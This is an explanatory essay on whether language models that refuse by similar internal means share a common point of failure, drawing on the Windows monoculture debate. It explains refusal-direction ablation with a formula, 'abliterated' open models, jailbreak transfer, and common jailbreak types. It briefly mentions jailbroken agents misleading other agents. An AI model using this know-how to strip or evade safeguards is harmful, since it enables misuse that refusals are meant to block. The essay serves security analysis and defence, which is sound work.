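# Shared refusal mechanisms in language models as a common point of failure

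## How models refuse, how refusal is defeated, and what a common-mode failure is

A language model refuses when it declines a request instead of answering it. For example, a commercial chatbot will usually refuse to write a phishing email, although it writes ordinary emails very well. Developers train models to refuse such requests, and users have long looked for ways around this training. They most often use jailbreaks, which are inputs written to make a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse.

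Although developers train their models separately, the models may resemble each other internally. If they refuse by similar means, a weakness that a jailbreak exploits in one model could exist in most of them. Judging how serious this is requires some knowledge of how models learn to refuse, how people defeat refusal, and why backups sometimes fail together, which engineers call common-mode failure.

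### How a model learns to refuse

Developers first train a language model to predict text, using an enormous body of writing, which leaves it able to continue almost anything, including harmful instructions. A second phase, post-training, turns the model into an assistant and gives it most of its tendency to refuse. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model example requests with ideal answers, some of which are refusals, and adjust its weights (the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves) until its answers closely resemble the examples. In reinforcement learning, which usually follows, the model writes its own answers, a scoring system grades them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

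Safety training can greatly reduce harmful answers, but how much depends on the method. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) applied three kinds of safety training to a version of Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, that had only been trained to predict text. Before safety training, the model gave harmful answers to 72% of 420 harmful prompts, some plain and some disguised. Training it to imitate good answers cut this to 31%, and training it to imitate both good answers and written reasoning about why a request is safe or harmful cut it to 8%. Training it on pairs of better and worse answers cut it to zero, but that version also refused 32% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, up from less than 1% before safety training.

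For years, models were usually trained either to comply fully or to refuse outright. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains why OpenAI moved away from this with GPT-5. A model trained on the binary choice judges a request by how it sounds. For example, o3, an earlier OpenAI model, fully answered a technical question but refused when asked for the same information in more suspicious words. The newer training grades the answer instead. The reward is *h* × *s*, where *h* measures helpfulness and *s* measures safety, each from 0 to 1. A very helpful answer that seriously breaks the safety policy earns nothing because *s* is 0, and a curt refusal earns little because *h* is low. The model does best by giving whatever help the policy allows, and it still declines when no part of the request is safe to meet.

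"Refusal" covers somewhat different behaviours in different models, and a model from 2024 and one from 2026 may not refuse the same requests. They might still share a refusal mechanism, the internal computation that makes a model decline a request it classifies as harmful.

### Activations, directions and ablation

While a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). Activations change with every input, whereas weights stay fixed once training ends. The computation runs through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how one layer's results reach the next. Each token has a running list of numbers called the residual stream, which begins as a code for the token itself. Every layer takes its input from this list and adds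 its output back in, so at any depth the residual stream is the sum of the starting code and the outputs of all earlier layers. The list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

A model's activation is a list of several thousand numbers that fix a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, much as two numbers fix a point on a map. How far north-east a town lies on the map depends on both of its coordinates, combined in fixed proportions. Similarly, a direction in a model's activations is a fixed mixture of the thousands of coordinates, and every activation has more or less of it. Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of models, find that many traits of a model's behaviour correspond at least roughly to such directions. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) counts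 refusal among these traits. A space of that size holds far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, many millions according to *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), and a change along one of them can leave the others almost unchanged.

To look for a refusal direction, researchers run the model on a batch of harmful requests and a batch of harmless ones, average the activations in each batch, and subtract one average from the other. The difference counts as a refusal direction only if removing it from the activations weakens refusal of harmful requests and adding it causes refusal of harmless ones.

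Taking a direction away is called ablation, and it needs one line of algebra. Let **x** be an activation and **r** the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. Then the new activation is

**x′ = x − (r · x) r**

The dot product **r · x** (the sum of the products of matching entries) measures how much of **r** the activation contains. The formula subtracts that much of **r** and leaves the part at right angles to **r** unchanged. In an example with two dimensions instead of thousands, if **r** = (0.6, 0.8) and **x** = (10, 5), the dot product is 6 + 4 = 10. The formula therefore subtracts 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8) and gives **x′** = (4, −3). The dot product of **r** with the new activation is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so **x′** contains none of **r**.

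If the subtraction happens throughout the model, no later layer can pick up the signal that would have led to a refusal. The model still processes the request, has the relevant knowledge it had before and writes fluently, but it now tends to answer. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported this in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* for 13 openly available chat models, after finding a direction separately in each. Later papers, such as *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), suggest that refusal is more complicated. The term "refusal direction" is also a little more specific than the evidence supports. In an earlier post about the same work, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the researchers made no claim about what the directions represent, and said they might represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing a person could interpret.

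Adding the refusal direction is useful to defenders. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026), for instance, uses it to strengthen refusal in models that handle images as well as text.

### Two kinds of attacker

Ablation requires access to a model's internals, which most users don't have. Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, distinguishes closed models from open-weight models. A closed model runs on servers its developer controls, and people can use it only through the developer's chatbot or programming interface. The developer can therefore change the model, limit access to it, take it offline, and monitor who uses it and for what. An open-weight model is a file that anyone with enough computing power can download, run, change and pass on, and nobody can recall it.

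An attacker who can only send prompts to a hosted model can see its replies but cannot see or directly alter its activations. The developer may also use separate filters to catch harmful requests and replies, and may close the account after noticing repeated suspicious attempts.

An attacker who holds the weights has far more freedom. They can read every activation, ablate a direction, fine-tune the model to stop refusing, or switch off any filter that came with it. They can also build the ablation into the weights, so that the edited model never produces the direction, and then publish the result. In a later comment on the 2024 post, Neel Nanda, who supervised the work, wrote that about 5,000 models on Hugging Face (the main public library of open models) had "abliterated" in their names. The word refers to an adaptation of this technique.

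The same person is sometimes both attackers. They can download an open model, use its internals to develop a jailbreak, and then send the finished text to a hosted model whose internals they cannot see. If the text works there unchanged, the jailbreak has transferred. Arditi and colleagues found, in what they called a preliminary analysis, that one family of jailbreak texts suppresses the refusal direction as the model processes the prompt. An attacker who can only write prompts can apparently reproduce part of the effect of ablation.

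### One key for many locks, or one way of picking them

"The same attack works on all of them" can mean two different things. A burglar might have one key that opens every door in a street, so that after the first door, the only work left is walking to the other houses. Or the burglar might have a way of picking locks that works on every make in the street. All the houses are still vulnerable, but the burglar has to reach each lock and pick it separately.

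A jailbreak that defeats several models with the same wording is a shared attack. Ablation is a shared procedure, a single method that defeats several models but that the attacker must run separately on each. The refusal direction found in one model is generally of no direct use in another, because the coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space, along with all the matrices that interact with it, without changing the model's behavior. Two models could therefore refuse by the same method and still have refusal directions that look unrelated when written out as numbers. If their residual streams differ in size, the ablation formula cannot be applied to one model using the other's **r**.

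A shared attack threatens both closed and open models, because anyone can paste text into a chat window. A shared procedure that needs weights threatens only the models whose weights the attacker has. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since a program that writes a new jailbreak for each model is also a procedure, and if it needs few enough resources, the distinction may hardly matter to those attacked. Still, evidence that a procedure works on every model is not evidence that a shared attack exists.

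### Monoculture and common-mode failure

In computer security, a monoculture is a population of systems so alike that they have the same weaknesses. The term comes from farming, where a single blight can destroy a field planted with one crop. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, applied it to Microsoft Windows, which in 2002 made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States. They argued that worms such as Slammer spread fast because nearly every computer had the same vulnerabilities, so an attack that worked on one would probably work on the next. They also drew a distinction that matters for language models. Extra copies of a system protect well against random faults, since the copies seldom fail at the same time, but they give little protection against an attack that can reach them all.

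A common-mode failure is the failure of several safeguards at once from one cause. Nuclear engineers have worried about such failures since the 1960s. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, now mostly uses the term "common-cause", though *On the definition of common-cause failures*, a technical note in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, observed that people use the term to mean different things. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) lists what makes redundant digital systems prone to these failures: identical requirements or designs, identical copies of software, and dependencies that nobody has identified. Even systems that come from different suppliers and look nothing alike can share an unidentified dependency. One remedy is forced diversity, which means deliberately building redundant systems by different methods so that their weaknesses differ.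 American rules require a reactor to have two independent systems for controlling the nuclear reaction, based on different design principles, and one of them must use control rods.

A little arithmetic shows how much hangs on this. Suppose an attack must get past two safeguards, say the model's own refusal and a separate filter that checks its answers, and that each misses 1 attack in 10. Send in 1,000 attacks. The first safeguard misses 100 of them. If the second fails independently, it misses a tenth of those 100, and 10 attacks get through, or 1 in 100. If the second is identical to the first, it misses precisely the same 100, and all of them get through: 1 in 10, as though the second safeguard did not exist. In general

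**P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed)**

and the whole dispute about diversity concerns the last factor. It is 0.1 for independent safeguards and 1 for identical ones. At 0.4, the pair misses 1 in 25. If the builders manage to make the second safeguard strong exactly where the first is weak, the factor falls below 0.1 and the pair does better than independence. Engineers have models of correlated failure for estimating where real systems fall.

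The analogy with reactors is limited because language models face attackers. A hidden defect in a reactor's software causes a failure only under some unusual condition, which may never occur. Attackers search for such conditions, try again when they fail, and reuse what works. A miss rate of 1 in 10 is therefore a less useful measure of safety than it would be in a power station. Overlap between safeguards also matters more, because an attack that defeats one of two identical safeguards will defeat the other.

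It is an open question whether language models from different developers form a monoculture of this kind, refusing by means so alike that one jailbreak, or one way of removing refusal, could defeat many of them at once. It is also unclear whether building them to differ would make people safer. One view is that shared refusal mechanisms are a common point of failure and developers should vary them deliberately. The opposing view is that a single well-guarded design that everyone tests and repairs is safer than a variety of weaker ones.

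## The view that shared refusal mechanisms endanger every model at once

Most of the reasoning in the case against shared refusal mechanisms comes from the argument that Geer and six co-authors made about Windows in 2003. That argument concerned millions of copies of one product. Language models from different developers are separate products, so applying the argument to them requires several further premises, most of which are factual claims that could be false.

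### The argument about Windows

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had warned American and European authorities about Microsoft, published the 2003 report but stated that Geer and colleagues had reached their conclusions independently. They began by arguing that power, food distribution, banking and emergency services all relied on networked computers, so anyone who could disable enough computers could do society great harm.

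They thought only two kinds of attack could do harm on that scale. One is an attack on something unique and indispensable, such as the computers that handle emergency calls. A government can identify such targets and pay to guard them. The other is a cascade, an attack that spreads uncontrollably from one machine to the next. A cascade is much harder to guard against because most of the machines in its path belong to ordinary people who know little about security.

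Cascades depend on the machines being alike. In *Monopoly Considered Harmful*, a short article that followed the report, Geer (2003) compared an infected computer to an infectious person, since each victim becomes an attacker. The infection spreads most easily when all the machines are identical, because it then only has to spread to those it has not yet reached. Geer concluded that "the only answer is platform diversity". Dave Aucsmith replied in the same pages that diversity has a cost.

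Rosenzweig (2021), in *The Cyber Monoculture Risk*, recalled that in 1970 more than 70% of American farmers grew the same variety of high-yield corn, and a blight destroyed more than 15% of North America's corn that year. The loss was very large, but the crop did not fail completely, even though it was nearly uniform.

Geer and colleagues doubted that Microsoft could simply have repaired the flaws. In 2003 Microsoft was issuing a patch about every six days, and few users could keep up. When the Slammer worm struck, the patch that would have stopped it was already six months old. They also argued that in software as complex as Windows, fixing one flaw tends to create another.

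Geer and colleagues also did not expect customers to solve the problem by leaving Microsoft. The company had tied its programs tightly to Windows and to one another, and anyone who had to exchange Office documents with other people needed Office too. Geer and colleagues called this lock-in, regarded the result as a market failure, and concluded that governments had to intervene.

They mainly wanted to make it easier to switch away from Microsoft's products. They proposed forcing Microsoft to publish the specifications that other programs need to work with Windows and Office, to encourage alternative suppliers of the same functions, and to develop future specifications jointly with other companies. Regulators might also require it to offer Office on rival systems such as Linux. For government and critical industries, they proposed that no operating system could run on more than 50% of the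 computers. They did not want regulators to split Microsoft into an operating-system company and an applications company, because that would leave two monopolies and the same uniform population of computers.

Geer later extended the argument beyond Microsoft. In Lawfare's *Heartbleed as Metaphor*, he discussed a coding error in encryption software used by many websites that belonged to different companies and looked nothing alike. He then argued in *A Rubicon* that redundancy adds to the risk against intelligent opponents, because every extra copy reproduces the vulnerability. He recommended essentially the same forced diversity that nuclear engineers use. This version of the argument comes closest to the worry about refusal, which also concerns separate products that share an internal mechanism.

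### From Windows to refusal

Two copies of Windows have the same flaws because they are the same program. Applying the argument to separately trained models requires another reason to expect the same flaws, usually that the models were trained in similar ways. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) describes today's models as built on a narrow technical base of overlapping training data, nearly identical architectures and shared post-training recipes.

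This premise is empirical, and it supports the argument only if the overlap includes the part of training that produces refusal. Two models could learn English from the same web pages but learn to refuse from quite different examples. Refusal training certainly varies to some extent, as OpenAI's change of approach with GPT-5 shows.

Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, can make models similar more directly. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into versions of Qwen and Llama, open models from other companies. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also point to community-made versions of open models from five developers, trained on outputs attributed to Claude Opus 4.5. If developers train many models on the outputs of a few, models that began differently may become more alike.

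It is uncertain whether students pick up a teacher's weaknesses along with its abilities, and this is again an empirical question. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues cite research in which a model passed on traits through data that showed no visible sign of them, so even a student that saw only worked mathematics problems might learn something about refusal.

Next, the shared training has to produce similar refusal mechanisms. This is also an empirical claim, and testing it means looking inside the models. Arditi and colleagues had to run ablation separately on each model, so it is only a shared procedure. The monoculture argument depends on the mechanisms being similar enough for one input to disrupt several. Similar training doesn't guarantee this, and models with quite different training might still develop the same mechanism if it is the easiest to learn.

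The danger depends more on whether jailbreaks transfer between models in practice, which is a separate empirical premise, than on how the models refuse. If one jailbreak works on ten models, all ten are exposed, whatever the reason. The mechanism matters for predicting and fixing the problem. If jailbreaks transfer because the models refuse in the same way, new jailbreaks should transfer too, and changing how some of the models refuse should reduce the problem. If they transfer for some other reason, varying the refusal mechanism might achieve nothing.

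*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) provides evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that all models are about equally exposed. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tested four leading models and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably into assisting with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no general-purpose jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. The methods that broke the two weaker models apparently did not work on the other two. The four models might still refuse by similar means, because the difference in cost could come from filters that developers add around a model.

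Jailbreaks also spread differently from worms. A computer infected with a worm attacks other computers, but a jailbroken chatbot normally just answers the person who jailbroke it, so people have to share the jailbreak text themselves. The comparison with worms is closer for AI agents, which can read and act on material from other agents. The risks listed in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, include malicious instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent.

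Finally, for this view to hold, the harm must grow with the number of models broken. That was fairly obvious with Windows, since every infected computer was another victim, but it's much less obvious with refusal. Someone who wants instructions for making a poison needs only one model to comply, and a second adds little. The number matters more if businesses have built different models into many products that one text could misdirect on the same day, or if people plan to switch to another model when the first proves unsafe. We would need evidence to know how common these situations are, and weighing one catastrophic misuse against thousands of minor ones also depends partly on values.

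### Why no developer would fix it alone

Even if all of these premises hold and every developer knows it, a developer who departed from the common recipe would pay the whole cost, while most of the benefit would go to others. For example, if a different method cost one developer $3 million and spared each of ten developers and their customers $1 million in expected damage, it would be well worth adopting for society as a whole, but the developer who paid for it would lose $2 million. Economists call this an externality, and it is the main reason holders of this view don't expect the market to produce enough variety.

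Lock-in is weaker for language models than it was for Windows. A person can try a second chatbot in minutes, whereas leaving Windows in 2003 meant replacing a great deal of software. Language models stay similar mostly because reusing a recipe that works is cheaper than inventing another. This fits the older writing on monoculture fairly well. Rosenzweig gives cost as the usual reason that organisations standardise their software, and Geer argues that efficiency gradually reduces the available mechanisms to one, whether a government chose that outcome or nobody did. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) similarly notes that making the AI agents in a group differ takes resources and gives up some of the benefits of standardisation.

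A developer would also have trouble noticing the problem, because safety tests usually measure how often attacks succeed on one model. It can lower that rate every year while its model's remaining weaknesses come to match those of other developers' models.

The 2003 remedies are hard to apply to language models. A 50% limit works for operating systems because anyone can count the computers that run Windows. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts the combined market share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 80%. Each company could hold well under 50%, and the same jailbreak might still work on all their models. A limit on shared mechanisms would require a way to measure how much two models share.

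### When a better method leaves everyone worse off

Even if developers converge on a recipe because it is good, using it everywhere isn't necessarily better than using a mixture of good and bad recipes, as Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. Under two fairly natural conditions, there is always some level of algorithm accuracy at which each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, although both would do better if neither used it. The first condition is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about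 who is best, the top candidate on either list is on average better than the second candidate on the same list. The second is that the firm choosing second does better when the other firm uses a less accurate ranking.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. Evaluators usually rank them correctly but sometimes put the best candidate last. Each of two human evaluators makes this mistake 10 times in 100, independently of the other, and the algorithm makes it only 3 times in 100.

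If both firms use the algorithm, they both miss the best candidate 3 times in 100 and hire the other two. This lowers the combined value of their hires by 10, so the average combined value is 15 − 0.03 × 10 = 14.7. If both use human evaluators, the second firm usually hires the best candidate when the first has missed them. Both firms miss the best candidate only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the time, so the average combined value is 15 − 0.01 × 10 = 14.9. The table gives the average value of one firm's hire.

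| | The other firm uses the algorithm | The other firm uses a human |
|---|---|---|
| **This firm uses the algorithm** | 7.35 | 7.66 |
| **This firm uses a human** | 7.31 | 7.45 |

The algorithm gives the higher figure in each column, so both firms adopt it. Each firm then averages 7.35, but would have averaged 7.45 if both had kept their less accurate human evaluators.

The losses in such models are often small. In an example with three firms and four candidates, Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated an average value of about 0.551 for each firm with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another example the loss was about 4%. They also found that sharing a ranking makes no difference under some kinds of error and can help under others.

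*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) later showed that in a more general version of the model, firms choosing selfishly always achieve at least half of the best possible total. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not Jon Kleinberg, who wrote the 2021 paper.) The guarantee assumes, roughly, that each source of advice is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. The loss is unbounded if there is no limit on how far advice can violate this assumption.

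Only the incentive carries over to refusal. Each developer can sensibly choose the safety recipe that works best for its own model, and none has a reason to consider the harm from everyone making the same mistakes.

The rest of the analogy is loose. Firms compete for the same candidates, so one firm's choice affects what is left for the other, whereas one model's refusal takes nothing away from another's. Without attackers, a better safety recipe that every developer adopts makes every model safer. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that monoculture can do harm under normal conditions, without any sudden shock. A shared jailbreak is such a shock, so their theorem doesn't demonstrate the danger that people fear with refusal. The reassuring bound from Kleinberg and colleagues doesn't settle the matter either, because attackers look for cases that the shared method gets wrong.

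Independent judgements can also help attackers, who may take a request that one model has declined to another that judges it differently. In hiring, a second opinion similarly helps a good candidate whom the first evaluator missed. How much this variety helps attackers depends largely on whether they need one compliant model or many.

### Who applies the argument to language models

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), published before chatbots were widely used, likened a flaw in a general-purpose model to a defect in a part used in many makes of car or aircraft. It called for research on how far similar training data makes models fail alike, and did not treat uniformity as inevitable.

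Most later versions concern many systems that run on the same model, or on a few similar ones. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that if a few similar models power most AI agents, the agents will have the same security vulnerabilities. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* calls the problem "monoculture collapse" and rates the risk highest where all the agents use one base model, because agents meant to back each other up can then fail on the same inputs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies the idea to software security. If the same model writes a program, defends it and tests it, a flaw that the model cannot recognise may get past all three stages. These cases resemble Windows quite closely because the shared component is the same, but they provide less support for claims about separately trained models.

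Models can also be similar in how they are packaged. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a scan of the internet for computers running open models through a program called Ollama. In the version that Red Sky Alliance reposted, the researchers report that one compression format was the most common in every kind of network they compared, from universities to home connections. They warn that a flaw in how models compressed this way handle text could affect a large share of these computers at once. Such a flaw could affect models from several developers, even if their safety training had nothing in common.

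*Underwriting the Agent Economy* takes the perspective of an insurer, who can cover many customers cheaply only if they don't all claim at once. It distinguishes dependence on a few providers from weaknesses common to the technology, such as universal jailbreaks. On this view, a business that buys models from several companies is less exposed to any one provider's mistakes but may still be exposed to a jailbreak that works on all of them.

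Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues make the claim most directly about models from different developers, citing both the 2003 report and Kleinberg and Raghavan. They argue that models that look diverse may form a "vulnerability monoculture" because common data and methods, and distillation from a few teacher models, lead them to share exploitable defects. They measure a group's diversity by how many different attacks it takes to break its models, not by how differently developers built them. Two groups could do equally well when their models are tested one at a time, even if a single attack would break every model in one group and each model in the other would require a new attack.

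## The view that one well-guarded design is safer than variety

Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who co-wrote the 2003 report on Windows, was still defending it in 2006, when he argued in eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* that the danger had grown. By 2010 he had partly changed his mind. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, he still thought that monoculture was dangerous, but he now believed that the argument against it left out differences in how people run the same program, understated the cost of variety, and overstated the benefit of having two or three kinds of system. He concluded that protecting the systems we already have matters more than making them differ.

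### Identical programs in different surroundings

Marcus Ranum, a security expert who debated Schneier in 2010, had rejected the 2003 report from the start. *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?* (Geer, 2004) quoted his reply: "There is no 'monoculture' here. My system isn't just Windows." Ranum's computer also had its own patches, firewall rules, browser settings and antivirus software, and hardly any other computer had the same combination. A year later, in the mailing list post *Re: MJR on Linux/OSS* (Ranum, 2005), he called the whole concept of software monoculture "ridiculous".

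Schneier came to accept much of this. He pointed to the Storm worm, which by his figures infected 1 to 10 million of the more than a billion computers it could in principle have infected, or at most about 1%. Some of the rest had up-to-date antivirus software, and others were on networks that kept the worm out.

Geer thought Ranum had confused a monoculture with a set of clones. In his view, computers form a monoculture once enough of them share a weakness, even if they differ in every other way, and people may not notice until after this has happened. Schneier's figures are consistent with this, since 1% of a billion computers is still 10 million.

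Developers also surround their hosted chatbots with filters and account monitoring. Two companies whose models refuse in the same way might build different filters, and a jailbreak that defeats both models would still have to get past each company's filters. Developers could therefore all train refusal by the best known method and vary the filters instead. Filters should also be easier to vary than models, because a developer can replace a filter without retraining the chatbot, though how well such filters work is a separate question.

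Dave Aucsmith described a similar arrangement in his 2003 reply to Geer, printed in *Monoculture*. Living things vary in many ways that protect them from disease, but they share much of their basic chemistry because it is so efficient. He thought computers should likewise vary in their firewalls and antivirus software and be standard elsewhere. Geer used the same chemistry as an example in 2004, and added that the genes behind it are the best protected that we have. Both could accept a common core if it was protected well enough.

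Relying on filters has two problems. Filters do little for open-weight models, since anyone with the weights can switch the filters off. There are also far fewer chatbots than personal computers. The variety that slowed the Storm worm came from a vast number of owners and network managers making their own choices, but everyone who uses a company's chatbot usually depends on the same few filters. If an attacker gets past them once, the same text will probably work from any account until the company notices.

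### What variety costs

Most companies that considered leaving the Windows monoculture decided against it because of the cost. Continental Airlines had a good reason to leave, as the Slammer worm had disrupted its operations in 2003. Its director of information security told eWeek that the airline had compared diversifying with staying on Windows and paying to secure it, and that diversifying would have required specialised staff for each kind of system. Aucsmith had similarly argued that airlines standardise their fleets to make them cheaper to buy, fly and maintain, rather than buying as many types of aircraft as possible in case one has a design defect.

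Schneier argued that one operating system secured by experts is much safer than two set up by people who know less. This worried him more than the cost of running two systems, which he didn't think would double because some of the expertise overlaps. eWeek's *Theres More than One Monoculture* went further and blamed many security failures on carelessness by programmers, administrators and users, which a deliberately more complicated mix of systems would probably make worse.

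A made-up example shows why it can be safer to concentrate testing on one design. Suppose each design starts with 48 serious weaknesses, and each month of testing finds and fixes half of those that remain. A team that spends four months on one design leaves 3 weaknesses. If it splits the four months evenly between two designs, it leaves 12 in each, or 24 in total. Anyone who finds one of the 3 can break every copy of the single design, but finding one of those 3 should be much harder than finding one of the 24.

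With refusal, the gain could be larger because many companies could test the same method. If ten developers trained refusal in the same way, each could learn from the other nine's tests, and outside researchers could concentrate on one method instead of ten. A developer that invented its own method to be different would have to find most of the flaws itself. Its models might also refuse more harmless requests, or fewer harmful ones, because fewer people had worked on the method.

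Geer didn't deny that variety is expensive, but he replied that insecurity costs more and that testing deals only with the weaknesses people find. An unreported flaw stays unrepaired, and in a monoculture it affects as many systems as possible. Wide use doesn't guarantee thorough testing either, as the Heartbleed error showed in encryption software that many websites used.

The comparison with airlines also concerns a single buyer. One airline can fly a single type of aircraft while its competitors fly others, so the world's aircraft vary without any airline paying for variety. Similarly, each AI developer could specialise in its own way of training refusal without needing expertise in a second. Developers already train their models separately and employ their own safety staff. The extra burden of variety is that developers can't copy a method that works, which may be a large burden for a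 small company and a fairly small one for a large company.

One defect can also ground an entire standard fleet. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, an alleged jailbreak for cyberattacks led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch. Customers could turn to other companies' models, but if the same jailbreak had worked on those models, the government would have had the same reason to shut them down.

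### Whether a few variants are enough

Schneier doubted that running two operating systems would protect a company nearly as much as growing hundreds of varieties of potato traditionally protected South American farmers. "In monoculture terms, two is little better than one", he wrote. He added that two systems might even be worse than one, because an attacker can enter a network through its weakest machine.

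Different products also tend to have the same kinds of flaws. Securosis' *Ranum’s Right, for the Wrong Reasons*, a comment on the 2010 debate, noted that a few familiar programming mistakes turn up in all software. If systems varied more, attackers would have to spend more time on each one, but they would still get in.

This objection seems to apply at least as strongly to refusal. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so even if each used a different method, there would be perhaps five or ten variants. Jailbreaks also come in a few broad kinds. Kumari's *Explained* lists some, including role-play, disguised wording, and a series of innocent questions that gradually approaches a forbidden subject. If every model is vulnerable to some version of role-play, an attacker who fails with one wording can try another. Varying the mechanism might then stop the same attack from working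 on several models but still leave attackers a procedure that works on all of them.

However, two variants can be far better than one if the attacker has to defeat both at once. *Security through Redundant Data Diversity*, by Nguyen-Tuong, Evans and colleagues, describes a system that uses several versions of a program as a single defence. The attacker must defeat all the versions with the same input, and the designers choose the differences so that, for certain kinds of attack, no input can do this. Schneier was thinking of a company with Windows on some desks and Linux on others, where the attacker can choose which to attack. A chatbot whose answers must pass a separate filter is closer to the redundant system, and even one additional variant could help it a great deal.

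Variety also slows attackers down if they have to write a new jailbreak for each model. If each jailbreak takes a skilled person two weeks, breaking ten models takes 20 weeks instead of two. If a program can write one in an hour, breaking all ten takes ten hours, and the delay hardly matters.

### A common design that varies automatically

Some researchers thought a single design could be combined with variety to get most of the advantages of both. *Building Diverse Computer Systems* (Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley, 1997) proposed making random changes to each copy of a program without altering its specified behaviour. The copies would differ internally, but everyone would still use the same program, manual and support staff.

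The best-known example is address randomisation. A running program keeps its instructions and data at numbered addresses in memory. If every copy has the same layout, an attacker can study one copy and learn where everything is in the others. Many worms exploited this by sending a program more data than it had room for. The excess overwrote a nearby address that determined which instructions the program would run next, replacing it with the address of instructions that suited the attacker.

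Randomisation puts the parts of a program in unpredictable places. The program works as before, but the attacker's address usually leads to the wrong place, so the program crashes instead of doing what the attacker intended. If the part the attacker needs is equally likely to be in any of 256 places, a worm that tries one address on each of 10,000 otherwise identical computers will take over about 39 of them instead of all of them. Microsoft added the technique to Windows Vista, and eWeek expected it to block most attacks of this kind, which about two-thirds of worms used.

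Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell University, made this technique part of a compromise. The US Air Force planned to run almost exactly the same software on all its new desktop computers and asked for an assessment of the risk. In *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), they reported the results of an October 2007 workshop with 18 speakers. They found that the risk depends on the kind of attack. The last column of the table gives a rough equivalent for language models, which they did not discuss.

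| Kind of attack | What it exploits | Effect of a common design | Rough equivalent for language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Mistakes in how someone set up the software | Helps, because experts can check one setup carefully | A business sets up its filters badly |
| Technology | Mistakes in the software itself | Harms, because every copy has the same mistake | A jailbreak exploits a weakness in refusal training |
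| Trust | Trust between machines on the same network | Helps somewhat, because varied machines give an attacker more ways in | A jailbroken AI agent misleads other agents that trust it |

Birman and Schneider (2009) advised the Air Force to go ahead with its common design because they believed that configuration mistakes caused most successful attacks at the time. They also expected attackers to turn to software flaws once the easy mistakes were gone, so they recommended moving quickly to Vista and its address randomisation. Their paper, *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, called a monoculture with automated diversity "a very sensible defense". The advice depended on a guess about which attacks were most common, and the workshop had no data to check it.

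They were also frank about what automatic variation cannot do. It usually turns a break-in into a crash, which is little comfort to a military commander who needs the computer to stay on. The record of a crash may reveal the secret layout. The protection is also only a matter of probability, so an attacker who can try repeatedly will do better. If the program in the earlier example chooses a new layout after every crash, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

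**1 − (255/256)ⁿ**

which is about 63% after 256 attempts. Finally, randomisation does not help when the weakness is in what the program is meant to do. If a web standard allows a page to run harmful code, for instance, every program that follows the standard will run it, however the program arranges its memory.

This last limit matters most for refusal. Rotating a model's residual stream, which leaves its behaviour unchanged, is a fairly close equivalent of address randomisation, because a refusal direction taken from one copy would not work in another. But a jailbreak is text, and a rotated copy responds to any text as the original does, so a jailbreak that works on the original will also work on the copy. Rotation would also do little to stop an attacker who has the weights, because they could find the refusal direction again in the rotated copy.

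To stop jailbreaks, the variation would have to change how a model responds to attacks without changing its ordinary answers. This is much harder than changing a program's memory layout, which programmers can do safely because the program's results shouldn't depend on it. Nobody has a comparable list of what can safely change in a language model. Developers therefore can't use the Windows compromise in the same form for refusal, although they could still combine a common method of refusal training with varied filters.

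### One repair for every model

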